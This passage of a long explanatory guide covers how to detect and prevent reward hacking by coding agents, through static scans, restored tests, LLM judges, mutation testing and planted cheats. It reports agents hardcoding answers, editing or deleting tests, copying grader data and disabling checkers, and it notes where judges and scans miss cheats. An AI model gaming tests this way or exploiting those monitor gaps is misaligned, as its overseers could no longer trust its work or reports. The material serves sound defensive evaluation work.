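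Jay Taylor, who created the copies, partly answers this objection in a comment that wasn't written in reply to it. Taylor says the team used popular public client libraries, which are ready-made code for communicating with each service, as a standard and aimed to make the copies fully compatible with them. Those libraries provide some independent evidence because they have to work with the real services. But they can miss a shared mistake about what a value means. A payment library that only passes on the number 9,600 would work equally well with a copy that wrongly interprets it as $9,600. Running a sample of scenarios on the real services would be a stronger check.

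The satisfaction score can also hide a serious fault. Suppose a team runs 20 scenarios 50 times each, and only the declined-card scenario fails, and it fails every time. The score is 95%, although the program mishandles every declined card. A separate score for each scenario would make this obvious. Scenarios that involve money or access rights should probably have to pass every time.

McCarthy's account is a company's description of its own method, not a controlled study. It gives no satisfaction scores or fault rates and doesn't compare the method with ordinary tests. It is good evidence that a small team can build such copies, but not that the resulting software is reliable. The method may also be expensive, since McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model use.

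### Faster parts and full training runs

Code can also work well alone without benefiting the whole system. This happened often in the study before SpecBench, in which Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up kernels, which are programs that run on graphics chips. The 43 tasks came from Kernel-Bench and included common steps in training AI models. Three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) each had 100 steps per attempt and could see only how fast the kernel ran by itself. The researchers then measured full training runs that used the finished kernel.

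In 73.8% of the optimisations, the kernel was faster in isolation, but the full training run either was no faster or failed. Without intervention, the rates ranged from 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. When the model reviewed its own work for signs of reward hacking after a random 15% of steps, the average rate fell from 78.5% to 61.5%. But reviewing after 10% or 20% of steps didn't lower it, so the improvement at 15% may be partly luck.

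Zhao and colleagues call all of these cases reward hacking, but an honest improvement can also get that label. Suppose an agent doubles the speed of a kernel that takes up 0.5% of training time, which should make the full run about 0.25% faster. If measurements typically vary by 1%, the run will appear no faster about 40% of the time, and the agent's work would then count as reward hacking under the experiment's rule.

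Whether an irrelevant speed-up is cheating depends on what the agent was asked to do. If the specification was to make the kernel faster for any valid input, the agent has met it, and the person who chose the task is responsible if the result has little value. If the specification was to make training faster, the result is reward hacking even if the agent didn't know the speed-up was irrelevant, but calling it a deliberate exploit would take more evidence. An agent that made `amount_due` ten times as fast would have done honest work, even though customers wouldn't notice because they spend nearly all their time waiting for the payment service.

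Other cases are clearly faults. The researchers mention disabling gradients, the calculations a model needs in order to learn, as one possible exploit. A kernel that did this could be very fast in isolation but useless for training.

The 73.8% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the agents cheated, but it does justify measuring the full training run before accepting a faster kernel. Separate counts of runs that failed, slowed down or stayed about the same would show how many optimisations did harm and how many made little difference.

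## What can static scans and reviewing models find without running the code?

Measuring a full training run or calling a payment sandbox takes time and money. Reading an agent's code change takes much less of both, and it can reveal things that the program's output never shows, such as a deleted test. A static scan automatically searches code, or a change to it, without running it. An LLM judge is a language model that reads the code, the record of the agent's actions, or both, and decides whether the work is genuine.

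### Text, syntax trees and data flow

The simplest scan is a text search. Searching the invoice program for "mock" outside the test files would find the fake-payment version, unless the agent had given its stand-in another name. The search would also flag a comment about a mock-up of the invoice page.

A syntax tree represents code as nested parts, such as a function that contains a condition, which in turn contains a comparison. A rule that searches the tree can ignore spacing, comments and names. The rule below finds every place where the program compares something with a fixed value and then returns a fixed value:

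```python
import ast

def find_stored_answers(source):
    return [node.lineno for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source))
            if isinstance(node, ast.If)
            and isinstance(node.test, ast.Compare)
            and isinstance(node.test.ops[0], ast.Eq)
            and isinstance(node.test.comparators[0], ast.Constant)
            and isinstance(node.body[0], ast.Return)
            and isinstance(node.body[0].value, ast.Constant)]
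```

This rule catches a stored answer written as `if total == 120: return 96`. But it would also flag honest code. If the owner asks for a delivery charge of $5 in the US and $15 elsewhere, an honest agent might write `if country == "US": return 5`. The rule would also miss the version that stores the answer in a lookup table, because `STORED.get(total, total)` contains no comparison. A second rule could flag lookup tables, but it would also flag the shop's price list.

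Data-flow analysis traces where values come from and where they go. One form, taint analysis, marks values and checks whether they can reach a particular point in the code. For the invoice program, a rule could require the card and the amount to reach a request to the payment service. The fake-payment version breaks this rule whatever the mock's name is. Such rules take more work because somebody has to list the starting points and destinations. The analysis can also lose track of a value when the program decides only at run time which function to call.

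None of these methods would catch the misreading. Replacing `>` with `>=` doesn't change the shape of the syntax tree or the flow of data, and only the specification shows which comparison is right.

### Warning signs and honest changes that resemble them

Most scans for cheating look for a few kinds of sign, and each has an honest counterpart:

| Kind of sign | What a scan can look for | An honest change that looks the same |
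| --- | --- | --- |
| Edited or deleted tests | Any change to an existing test file | Correcting an expected value that contradicts the specification |
| Weaker assertions | A missing assertion, or one that now accepts more results | Removing a check on a feature that the owner has dropped |
| Skipped tests | A new instruction to ignore an existing test | Skipping a test that can't run on one operating system |
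| Constants copied from test data | The same number in new program code and in a test | The $100 limit, which the boundary test also uses |
| Swallowed errors | New code that catches every error and carries on | Ignoring a failure to write an optional log entry |
| Different behaviour under test | New code that checks whether a test is running | Sending charges to the sandbox during tests |

Rules of this kind can flag far more honest work than cheating. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, applied such rules to 2,499 runs of a small coding agent that they had trained at Microsoft Research. They also looked for runs in which the agent had searched the web or the project's history for the published fix. The rules were deliberately broad and flagged 546 runs. An LLM judge read these and confirmed cheating in 31, or 5.7% of them. The other flags often came from ordinary debugging with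 the version history, new regression tests, or correct boundary conditions. For one project, about 200 of 220 submitted changes contained identical configuration lines that were there before the agent started.

Judging some of these cases requires knowledge of the task. In the algebra library SymPy, the correct fix removed an error raised when taking the minimum of no values, so an agent was right to change the test to expect a value instead of the error. Another repair switched to a different method for matrices with five or more rows, the size at which the reported failure began. That is a special case for the reported example, but a scan can't distinguish it from an ordinary boundary condition.

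The 5.7% figure depends on the judge's accuracy. The judge also wasn't given the runs that the rules had passed, so the study can't show how many cheats the rules missed.

Rules work much better in an environment built for them. Thaman classified runs with fixed rules based on logs of commands and file access, then checked 100 of the results by hand. Only three of 50 flagged runs were false alarms, and none of 50 unflagged runs contained an exploit. The tasks contained files that an honest agent had no reason to open, so opening one was a clear sign of cheating. But with a sample of only 50, up to about 6% of all unflagged runs could still contain exploits, which would nearly double the benchmark's overall exploit rate.

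### Restoring the tests

When a scan flags an edited test, somebody has to decide whether the edit was honest. The owner can avoid making the verdict on the program depend on that decision:

1. Before the agent starts, save a clean copy of the tests and their settings where the agent can't change it.
2. When the agent stops, copy only the program's own files into a fresh environment.
3. Add the clean tests, run them there, and record the results outside the agent's workspace.
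4. Compare any test changes that the agent proposes with the specification, separately from the program.

The edited-test version now fails because the clean test still requires $96. This works even if the scan misses the edit. An agent that honestly corrected an expected value from $95 to $96 will also fail the clean test, but the fourth step alerts the owner to the correction.

SWE-bench Verified restores its test files before scoring, and Hamin and Edelman found that this protection worked. Five models had tried editing tests, for example to change expected outputs or skip failures, and none of the edits affected a score. But o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with code that fitted the tests without properly fixing the problem. In one, the agent disabled a failing internal check in the program. Restoring the tests can't prevent that, because the change is in the program itself.

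As with golden files, making test files read-only protects less than restoring them. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) studied 419 episodes of cheating across 178 task setups from three benchmarks and worked out which episodes each protection alone would have made impossible. Many setups let agents alter something the checks relied on. Read-only task files would have prevented this in only a third of those setups, because an agent could still change the surrounding software or hide something in the work it submitted. Running the final checks in a separate environment would have removed 82% to 95% of the exposure to each of four kinds of weakness, including this one and access to hidden answers.

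Blocking the network would have removed only 2% of the exposure to hidden answers and altered files, because most of the cheating in this collection was local. Blocking the network matters much more when the answers are public, as with the published fixes for SWE-bench Pro.

No form of isolation helped when a check gave a pass after something went wrong or accepted work that didn't do the task. In one mathematical task, the agent's submission included a setting that turned off part of the proof checker. Although the checker ran in a separate environment, it applied the setting and gave full marks. For the same reason, the owner of the invoice program should copy over the program's files but not any test settings the agent wrote.

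Data-flow analysis can find these weaknesses before an agent starts. Zheng and colleagues used one form of it, taint analysis, to find ways an agent could influence its score. Over five attempts per task, it found 77% to 100% of the complete routes that agents had exploited, depending on the benchmark, compared with 23% to 94% for an earlier scanner. It was worse at identifying the particular channel an agent had used, which it did in 43% to 78% of cases.

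### Measured effects of hardening and locking

Thaman compared an ordinary test environment with a hardened one. The hardened environment had stricter output formats, protected scoring files, less file access, randomised intermediate results, and checks that the agent had completed each step. Across 13 models, the exploit rate was 6.5% in the ordinary environment and 0.8% in the hardened one. Agents completed 83.2% of tasks in the ordinary environment and 82.8% in the hardened one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

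Stricter formats and protected scoring files reduced exploits by 41.5% on their own, and limiting file access reduced them by 36.9%. All the measures together reduced them by 87.7%.

A simple measure can stop an agent from cheating. In one example, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. It noticed a folder of data meant for the grader and copied the answers in two calls. When Thaman removed the folder, the same agent solved the task honestly.

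The remaining 0.8% is a lower bound, since Thaman's rules can miss exploits and a more capable agent might find subtler ones. When Thaman made the honest solution harder without changing the available shortcuts, the exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), agents had to improve a machine-learning model and could edit the code that trained and scored it. They could cheat by changing the scoring code or by training on the test data. Atinafu and Cohen tested two locks against this cheating, separately and together. One lock scored the model with a clean external copy of the scoring code, and the other blocked access to the test data during training.

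Scripted attacks succeeded in every run without locks and in every run with only one lock, where they used the other route. With both locks, they failed in all 120 runs for each of the two language models. A team that protects its test files but leaves the answers readable should expect attacks to succeed by reading the answers.

When the language models worked without a script, they tried to change the scoring code in half of the runs and never tried to use the test data. Locking the scoring code reduced successful tampering to zero but increased the median running time by about 25% to 31%. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, both locks together added only about 2% to the running time.

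The 50% figure is a poor guide to current agents because the study used three tasks and two small, old models, and counted any edit to the scoring file as an attempt. Each model ran in two agent setups, so an even 50% could also mean that one setup always edited the file and the other never did. The lock's success applies more generally, because an agent's edits can't affect a copy it can't reach.

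### EvilGenie's comparison of three detectors

EvilGenie compares held-out tests, edit detection and LLM judges on the same solutions. Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The tests agree with the problem in 145 of them. The other nine are ambiguous because the tests reject some correct answers or contradict the problem.

Each agent had ten minutes and a folder containing the problem, a file for its solution, the visible tests and the script that ran them. It could read and edit everything in the folder. Gabor and colleagues had held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The main comparison used Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

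Cheating was rare on the 145 clear problems. Codex hardcoded answers on one, Claude Code on three and Gemini on none. On the nine ambiguous problems, Codex hardcoded answers on four, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. Some of the ambiguous problems are almost impossible to pass honestly, so hardcoding on them is weaker evidence of how an agent would treat a solvable task.

People reviewed the solutions that an automatic method had flagged, 27 problems in total. The three methods compared with that review as follows:

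| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Held-out tests | 14 solutions passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Seven were cheats, three were rough shortcuts and four were honest mistakes. |
| Edit detection | Gemini deleted the test script in five or six runs and modified it in one. Its solution was correct every time. |
| GPT-5 as judge | It missed two of 12 cheats and wrongly flagged three of the other 296 solutions by Codex and Claude Code. |

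The paper gives the number of deletions as six in one place and five in another. Gemini deleted the test script after its solution had passed. Gabor and colleagues attribute this to training that taught it to clean up its own test files, and they call it misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking. An owner would want to know about a deleted test, but a rule that rejected code for the deletion would have rejected only correct solutions, which would have passed if the script had been restored.

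The held-out tests missed two kinds of bad solution. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed every test, including the held-out ones, without solving the whole problem. Some other solutions contained hardcoded answers but failed the visible tests, so they didn't show the expected pattern of passing the visible tests and failing the held-out ones. This second group is harmless to an owner who only wants to reject bad code, because the visible tests already reject it.

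GPT-5 did well, missing only two of 12 cheats, but a sample that small is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 2% to 48%. People also checked only a few of the solutions that no method had flagged, so there may have been more cheats. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. GPT-5 was given the problem and the finished code but not the tests, so it couldn't detect that the agent had fitted its solution to the incorrect test.

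Gabor and colleagues' conclusion that held-out tests added little to the judge may be compatible with the large gaps that Zhao and colleagues found on SpecBench, because the held-out tests were different. EvilGenie's were randomly drawn from the same set as the visible tests and checked short programs that do one thing, while SpecBench's tested combinations of features in much larger programs. Gabor and colleagues also examined only whether held-out tests find cheats that a judge misses, whereas the SpecBench gap includes ordinary faults, which a judge looking for cheating could rightly ignore.

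### Judges on longer runs

A contest solution is short enough for a judge to read in full alongside the problem, but an agent's work on a real project may include dozens of commands and edits, most of them legitimate.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a test for reviewing models. Of its 517 records of coding sessions, 249 are honest and the rest cover 54 kinds of cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, with instructions to make the cheating subtle, and three software engineers checked them.

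GPT-5.2 did best, scoring 63% when it could compare several sessions at once and 45% when it judged one session at a time. Deshpande and colleagues call this score a detection rate, but they define it as macro F1, an average of how well the judge identified cheating sessions and how well it identified honest ones. It therefore isn't the share of cheats found. On an even mix of cheating and honest sessions, tossing a coin would score about 50%.

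A low score can come from missed cheats rather than false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged sessions one at a time, it raised no false alarms but missed most of the cheats. Its score rose by 34 points when it could compare ten sessions. A team could get some of this benefit by having a judge compare several changes at once.

The judges were best at naming the cheat when it involved changing tests or targeting particular test cases, and much worse when it involved leaked information or misused tools. So they are strongest where clean tests and held-out inputs already give good protection. They also tended to clear a cheat if the user in the session had accepted the work or the agent had openly described its shortcut, so an agent's own account of its work may sway the judge.

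Newer results are better but still involve many false alarms. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports these figures for 1,577 coding runs:

| Judge | Cheats caught | Honest runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.2% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.3% | 3.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 67.0% | 4.2% |

The researchers set each judge's threshold using runs from the same environment, aiming for a 5% false alarm rate. A team with different tasks may get worse results.

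Locating the cheating in a run is harder than suspecting the run. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tested whether models could point to the cheating commands in 169 records. GPT-5.6 Sol found 69% of the cheating commands on average, but only 55% of the commands it pointed to were part of a cheat.

Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 93.6% of runs, but each matched the human verdict in only 19 of 25 checked cases (76%). That figure probably understates their accuracy, because the check focused on disputed cases. But even when the two judges agreed, they matched the human verdict in only 18 of 23 cases.

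A transcript also leaves out facts that a judge may need, such as which files the final checks used. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, a model that read only the transcript and the result correctly judged 36% of runs. Their system, which also had records from the test environment, was right in 96% of the cases it decided, but it declined to decide 12.5% of all cases.

### The share of flags that are real

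If a share p of changes are cheats, and a check catches a share d of them while flagging a share f of honest changes, then

share of flags that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a judge catches 63% of cheats and flags 1% of honest changes. TRACE's 63% is a different kind of score, so this is only an illustration, and the false-alarm rate is lower than any in the table above. The rows below compare this judge with Kimi K2.5 on 10,000 changes, using 0.8%, the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list, and 5%:

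| Judge | Cheating rate | Cheats flagged | Honest changes flagged | Flags that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 63% caught, 1% false alarms | 0.8% | 50 of 80 | 99 of 9,920 | 34% |
| 63% caught, 1% false alarms | 5% | 315 of 500 | 95 of 9,500 | 77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.8% | 70 of 80 | 466 of 9,920 | 13% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5% | 436 of 500 | 447 of 9,500 | 49% |

At the lower cheating rate, about 50 of the first judge's 150 flags are real, and 30 cheats get through. At 5%, about 315 of its 410 flags are real, but 185 cheats get through.

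Catching more cheats can take much more review time. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, the first judge's 150 flags at the lower rate take 25 hours. Kimi K2.5's 536 flags take 89 hours and reveal 20 more cheats. The extra time may be worth it for code that charges customers' cards, but probably not for a program that formats reports.

Prevention also lowers the share of flags that are real, because it leaves fewer cheats to find. Thaman's hardening reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. With the first judge, about 81% of flags would be real before hardening and 34% after it. A team might mistake this drop for a sign that its judge had got worse. For half of the flags to be real at the 0.8% exploit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5%.

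### Setting up a review

False alarms can be useful while a team is still developing its reviewing model. Hamin and Edelman recommend starting with an "overzealous" reviewing model, such as one that flags any internet search, and having people read what it flags. The team can then narrow the instructions, which is easier than discovering a kind of cheat that the reviewing model never reported.

Their other advice is mostly to give the judge more information. CAISI's reviewing models had trouble telling from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, so the researchers supplied the result. They also supplied the intended solution and examples of what to flag and what to leave alone. Clearer rules in the agent's instructions also reduced false alarms. For the invoice program, the judge should get the code change, the record of the agent's commands, and the specification, including the sentence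 about orders of exactly $100. It could then notice the misread comparison, which the scans can't, although it may misread the sentence as the agent did.

Hamin and Edelman also combine verdicts from several models. This evens out occasional mistakes by one model, but not mistakes that the models share. They suggest having the judge cite the messages that support its verdict, so that a person can check them quickly. They also suggest keeping the person's decisions to test later versions of the judge.

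CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes later work with the UK's AI Security Institute and other evaluators on building and checking such tools, including the open-source Inspect Scout. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) gives examples of Inspect Scout scanners. One uses a text pattern to find commands that failed because a program was missing, and another uses a language model to decide whether an agent refused a task. The same division suits code review. A text search can list every skipped test with very little compute, and a model or a person can then decide whether each skip was justified.

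## How can you tell whether the checks would catch a cheat?

A check that has never rejected anything may have received only good work, or it may be unable to reject bad work. Its owner can find out which by running it on programs with known faults. A tool can produce the simplest of these programs automatically.

### Mutation testing

For the invoice program, mutation testing takes five steps:

1. Run the tests on the unchanged program. They must all pass, or later failures would mean nothing.
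2. Make a copy with one small change, such as `>=` in place of `>`. This copy is a mutant.
3. Run the tests on the mutant. If any test fails, the tests have killed the mutant. If they all pass, it has survived.
4. Repeat with other changes and divide the number of killed mutants by the total. The result is the mutation score.
5. Read the survivors. Each one points to a missing test or to a change that makes no difference.

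The table shows five mutants. The first two columns of results use the genuine program, and the last uses the misread one, with a test that repeats the misreading:

| Change | Genuine program, tests at $50 and $120 | Same, plus a test that $100 costs $100 | Misread program, tests at $50 and $120, plus a test that $100 costs $80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap `>` and `>=` | survives | killed | killed |
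| `100` becomes `101` | survives | survives | killed |
| Reverse the comparison to `<` | killed | killed | killed |
| `0.80` becomes `0.81` | killed | killed | killed |
| `*` becomes `/` | killed | killed | killed |
| **Mutation score** | **60%** | **80%** | **100%** |

On the genuine program, the tests don't catch the `>=` mutant until somebody adds one for an order of exactly $100. Catching the mutant with a limit of $101 takes one more test, for an order of $100.01.

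Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. Suppose the program handles coupons with this line:

```python
if coupon > 0: total = total - coupon
```

Changing `>` to `>=` in the coupon condition only makes the program subtract zero when there is no coupon. This is an equivalent mutant, an edit that doesn't change the program's behavior, so no test can catch it. The same edit to the discount rule creates a real fault. No method can identify every equivalent mutant, so a person or a model has to review the mutants that survive the tests before anybody writes more tests.

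The main weakness of mutation testing, as the last column of the table shows, is that a mutation score can't show whether the code or the tests agree with the specification. Swapping `>=` for `>` repairs the misread program, but the test that requires $80 then fails, so the tool counts the correct program as a killed mutant. The wrong test even earns a higher score than the right one. The score measures only how sensitive the tests are to small changes in the code.

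### Restored bugs and what the scores predict

Bringing back bugs from a project's past is a more realistic way to try out the checks, because programmers actually made those bugs. The owner undoes an old fix in a copy of the program and sets aside the test that came with the fix, since it was written to catch that bug. The remaining checks then run on both the copy and the fixed program. A check detects the bug if it rejects the copy and accepts the fixed program. The check has to accept the fixed program because otherwise a check that rejects everything would count as detecting the bug.

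Researchers can use such bugs to test whether mutation scores predict how well tests catch real bugs. Earlier studies, mostly of tests written by people, had found that the scores predict this only weakly when test suites are the same size. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen repeated this work with 101,123 tests by 11 models, covering 318 Java methods with known bugs. They also measured branch coverage, the share of a program's decision outcomes that the tests run. In `amount_due`, the two outcomes are discount and no discount.

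When the models wrote their tests from the fixed code, those with higher average branch coverage and mutation scores also found more of the bugs. Both correlations were about 0.86, and they mostly remained strong or moderate when the researchers gave every suite the same number of tests. But each is based on only 13 data points, with two models counted twice because they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 0.96. Among test suites by the same model, the correlations were weak. The scores are therefore more useful for choosing a model to write tests than for judging an individual suite it writes.

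When the models wrote tests from the buggy code, coverage was a poor guide to bug detection, even for comparing models. The researchers didn't calculate mutation scores for these tests, because mutation testing needs every test to pass at the start and would have to discard any test that exposed the bug. A team that measures an agent's tests on the agent's own code may unknowingly be using buggy code too.

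### Meta's tests for particular faults

Standard mutants are made without regard to what a program is for. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a past privacy fault. A language model puts a similar fault into another piece of code, and the system keeps the mutant only if all the existing tests pass on it. The model then judges whether the mutant is equivalent to the original code. If it isn't, the model writes a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

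In late 2024 the system went through 10,795 classes (units of code) from products such as WhatsApp and Instagram. It made 9,095 mutants that the existing tests missed, classified 4,660 of them as real changes in behaviour, and produced 571 new tests. A rule that new tests must add line coverage would have discarded 277 of these tests. In their reviews, engineers accepted 73% of the tests but judged only 36% relevant to privacy.

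On its own, the model found 47% of the equivalent mutants, and 79% of the mutants it labeled equivalent were. Simple preprocessing raised these figures to 96% and 95%.

The system tells the model that the original code is correct. This is reasonable for code that has worked for years, but for the misread invoice program, the system could write a test that requires $80.

Meta has since tried tests that are supposed to fail. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model reads a proposed change, infers its purpose and lists what could go wrong. The model puts those faults into copies of the old version, called mutants, and writes tests that pass on the old version and fail on the mutants. The system then runs the tests on the proposed change. A failure means the change has altered some behaviour, perhaps by accident.

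This method flagged 7.9% of the 617 changes it wrote tests for. Foster and colleagues' system, which wrote tests without any information about the change, flagged 1.6% of the changes it wrote tests for. Becker and colleagues analysed 22,126 tests across all the methods they compared.

Most flagged differences are intended, so reviewers and automatic filters first removed the likely false alarms. The team then asked 41 engineers whether a particular difference was expected. Eight of the differences were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm, because the message described the changed behaviour in plain words and they didn't have to read a test. Meta (2026) presents this as a way to spare engineers from writing and reviewing test code.

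The same question would work well for the invoice program: "An order of $100 used to cost $100 and now costs $80. Is that expected?" The owner knows what the discount should be and can answer without reading any code.

### Planted cheats

Most cheats are very different from standard mutants. For example, no mutation tool replaces a payment service with a mock or edits the tests. The owner can write such cheats by hand, or ask an agent to write them, and submit each one exactly as an agent would submit finished work. The checks should reject all of them.

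For the invoice program, the owner can submit the four bad versions and an empty solution, which is the old program unchanged. The stored-answer version's table is longer here and holds every expected charge from the visible tests and the golden file.

The table applies when the agent can read only the visible tests and the golden file, and the owner restores the approved golden file before the final run.

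| Check | Empty | Stored answers | Edited test | Fake payment | Misreading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible tests as the agent left them | **caught** | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| Visible tests from a clean copy | **caught** | missed | **caught** | missed | missed |
| 20% off random orders over $100 | **caught** | **caught** | **caught** | missed | missed |
| Hidden tests at $99.99, $100.00 and $100.01 | **caught** | **caught** | **caught** | missed | **caught** |
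| Held-out order of $137.42 | **caught** | **caught** | **caught** | missed | missed |
| Golden file | **caught** | missed | **caught** | missed | **caught** |
| Comparison with the old program up to $100 | missed | missed | missed | missed | **caught** |
| Sandbox record of a $120 order | **caught** | missed | **caught** | **caught** | missed |
| Scan for changed test files | missed | missed | **caught** | missed | missed |
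| Reviewing model with the specification | varies | varies | varies | varies | varies |

Together, the hidden boundary tests and the sandbox record catch all five cheats. The test with random orders is a sensible third check in case the boundary tests leak. The scan doesn't change the verdict on the program, but it lets the owner see that somebody changed a test.

A reviewing model can give different verdicts on the same submission, so the owner should submit each cheat several times. Even if the model rejects a cheat all 20 times it is submitted, it could miss that cheat up to about 14% of the time (the upper 95% confidence limit).

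The reason for each rejection matters too. If the fake-payment version fails because the test computer has no password for the sandbox, the check hasn't detected the cheat, and it would reject honest work as well. The genuine program and a second correct program with a different internal design should therefore go through the same checks, and both must pass.

Checks that reject these five submissions may still miss a cheat that nobody has thought of. When a new cheat turns up in real work, the owner can add it to the set and rerun the whole trial. The set should also include restored bugs.

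### ImpossibleBench

Agents can also supply cheats. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took existing coding tasks and changed the tests to contradict the specification. The agent has instructions to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so an agent that passes must have cheated, and no judge has to decide whether it did.

The tasks contain two kinds of contradiction. A one-off task has one wrong expected value. In the invoice program, for example, a visible test might require $95 for a $120 order when the specification requires $96. A conflicting task has two incompatible tests, so one might require $96 and the other $95 for the same order. An agent can pass the one-off version by adding a special case for $120. To pass the conflicting version, it needs a stranger trick, such as counting calls and returning a different answer the second time, which some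 agents did. Others edited the tests, or returned an object programmed to count as equal to whatever the test compares it with.

A language model wrote the contradictions. For tasks from SWE-bench, which come from real software projects, Zhong and colleagues ran each changed test on the developers' correct fix and on an empty solution. They dropped the task if either passed, which removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones.

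This trial couldn't detect broken test files, because it only required solutions to fail, and a broken file fails every solution. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones had broken test files, which, for example, didn't compile or stopped with an error on loading.

The benchmark's original scores are now history. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of one-off tasks made from short contest problems. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran newer Anthropic models on the contest problems in November 2026:

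| Model | One-off tasks passed | Conflicting tasks passed | Cheating rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 1.7% |

Every one of these passes came from a special case in the program. The combined rate doesn't show that Sonnet cheated 43% of the time when a simple special case was enough. Ghosh tested one company's models on single-function problems and gave them more tools than GPT-5 had for its 2.9%, so the two sets of scores can't be compared as a trend. They also don't replace the old SWE-bench figures. Newer models don't always cheat less. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness.

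Phan and colleagues noted that agents may openly repair the inconsistent tests in ImpossibleBench. Such a repair breaks an explicit instruction, but it is much less worrying than a hidden special case. How often agents cheat also depends heavily on the wording of the instructions. On contest problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when told to pass all the tests, and 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any flawed test.

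The benchmark is useful for testing checks mainly because it supplies cheats that agents really wrote. Zhong and colleagues used them to test LLM judges, which caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. The owner of the invoice program could do the same on a small scale by putting the $95 test among the visible ones, collecting the submissions that pass, and seeing whether the other checks reject them. A held-out test that expects $96 for a $120 order would reject them.

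### Easily hacked problems as canaries

A team may also want to know when its agent starts to cheat, perhaps after switching to a new model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* proposes canaries, which are easily hacked problems mixed into a set of ordinary ones. An agent inclined to cheat should do so on these problems first.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own weak checker, and a secure checker evaluates the same solutions. In the simplest type, the weak checker accepts any program that contains a particular comment. A program that passes the weak checker but fails the secure one has probably used the exploit. However, it may instead be an honest attempt with a bug that the weak checker's few tests missed, and EleutherAI found many such cases.

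It is still unclear whether canaries work. EleutherAI listed this as something to test, but had trouble getting its models to learn to cheat at all and reported no result for canaries.

A set of canaries would have to be fairly large. If an agent cheats on 5% of its opportunities, a team needs 59 canaries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one cheat, and 373 if the agent cheats on only 0.8%. An agent might also recognise an easy exploit as a trap but take a subtler one elsewhere. Phan and colleagues similarly warn that a low score on CheatBench shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they planted.

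### Tests that reject correct solutions

You can plant cheats to learn which ones a set of checks misses, but to find false alarms, somebody has to examine the correct work that the checks reject. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes such an audit. Experts had already reviewed the benchmark in 2024, when three of them read each candidate problem and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified.

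OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tests require a particular design | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions |
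| The tests check behaviour outside the description | 18.8% | The description covers one reported fault, but the tests cover three |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, and flawed tests are one reason for failing. The 82 flawed problems it found mean that at least 16.4% of the 500 are flawed.

Flawed tests also change what a pass means. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A capable programmer new to the project would probably fail this test, but a model trained on the answer could pass. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where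 agents later turned out to be retrieving many of the published fixes.

Smaller projects can use the audit's starting point too. If three agents' invoice programs all fail the same hidden test, the owner should compare that test with the specification before asking for more repairs. The test may be wrong, or the agents may all have misread the specification in the same way.

### A channel for reporting a wrong test

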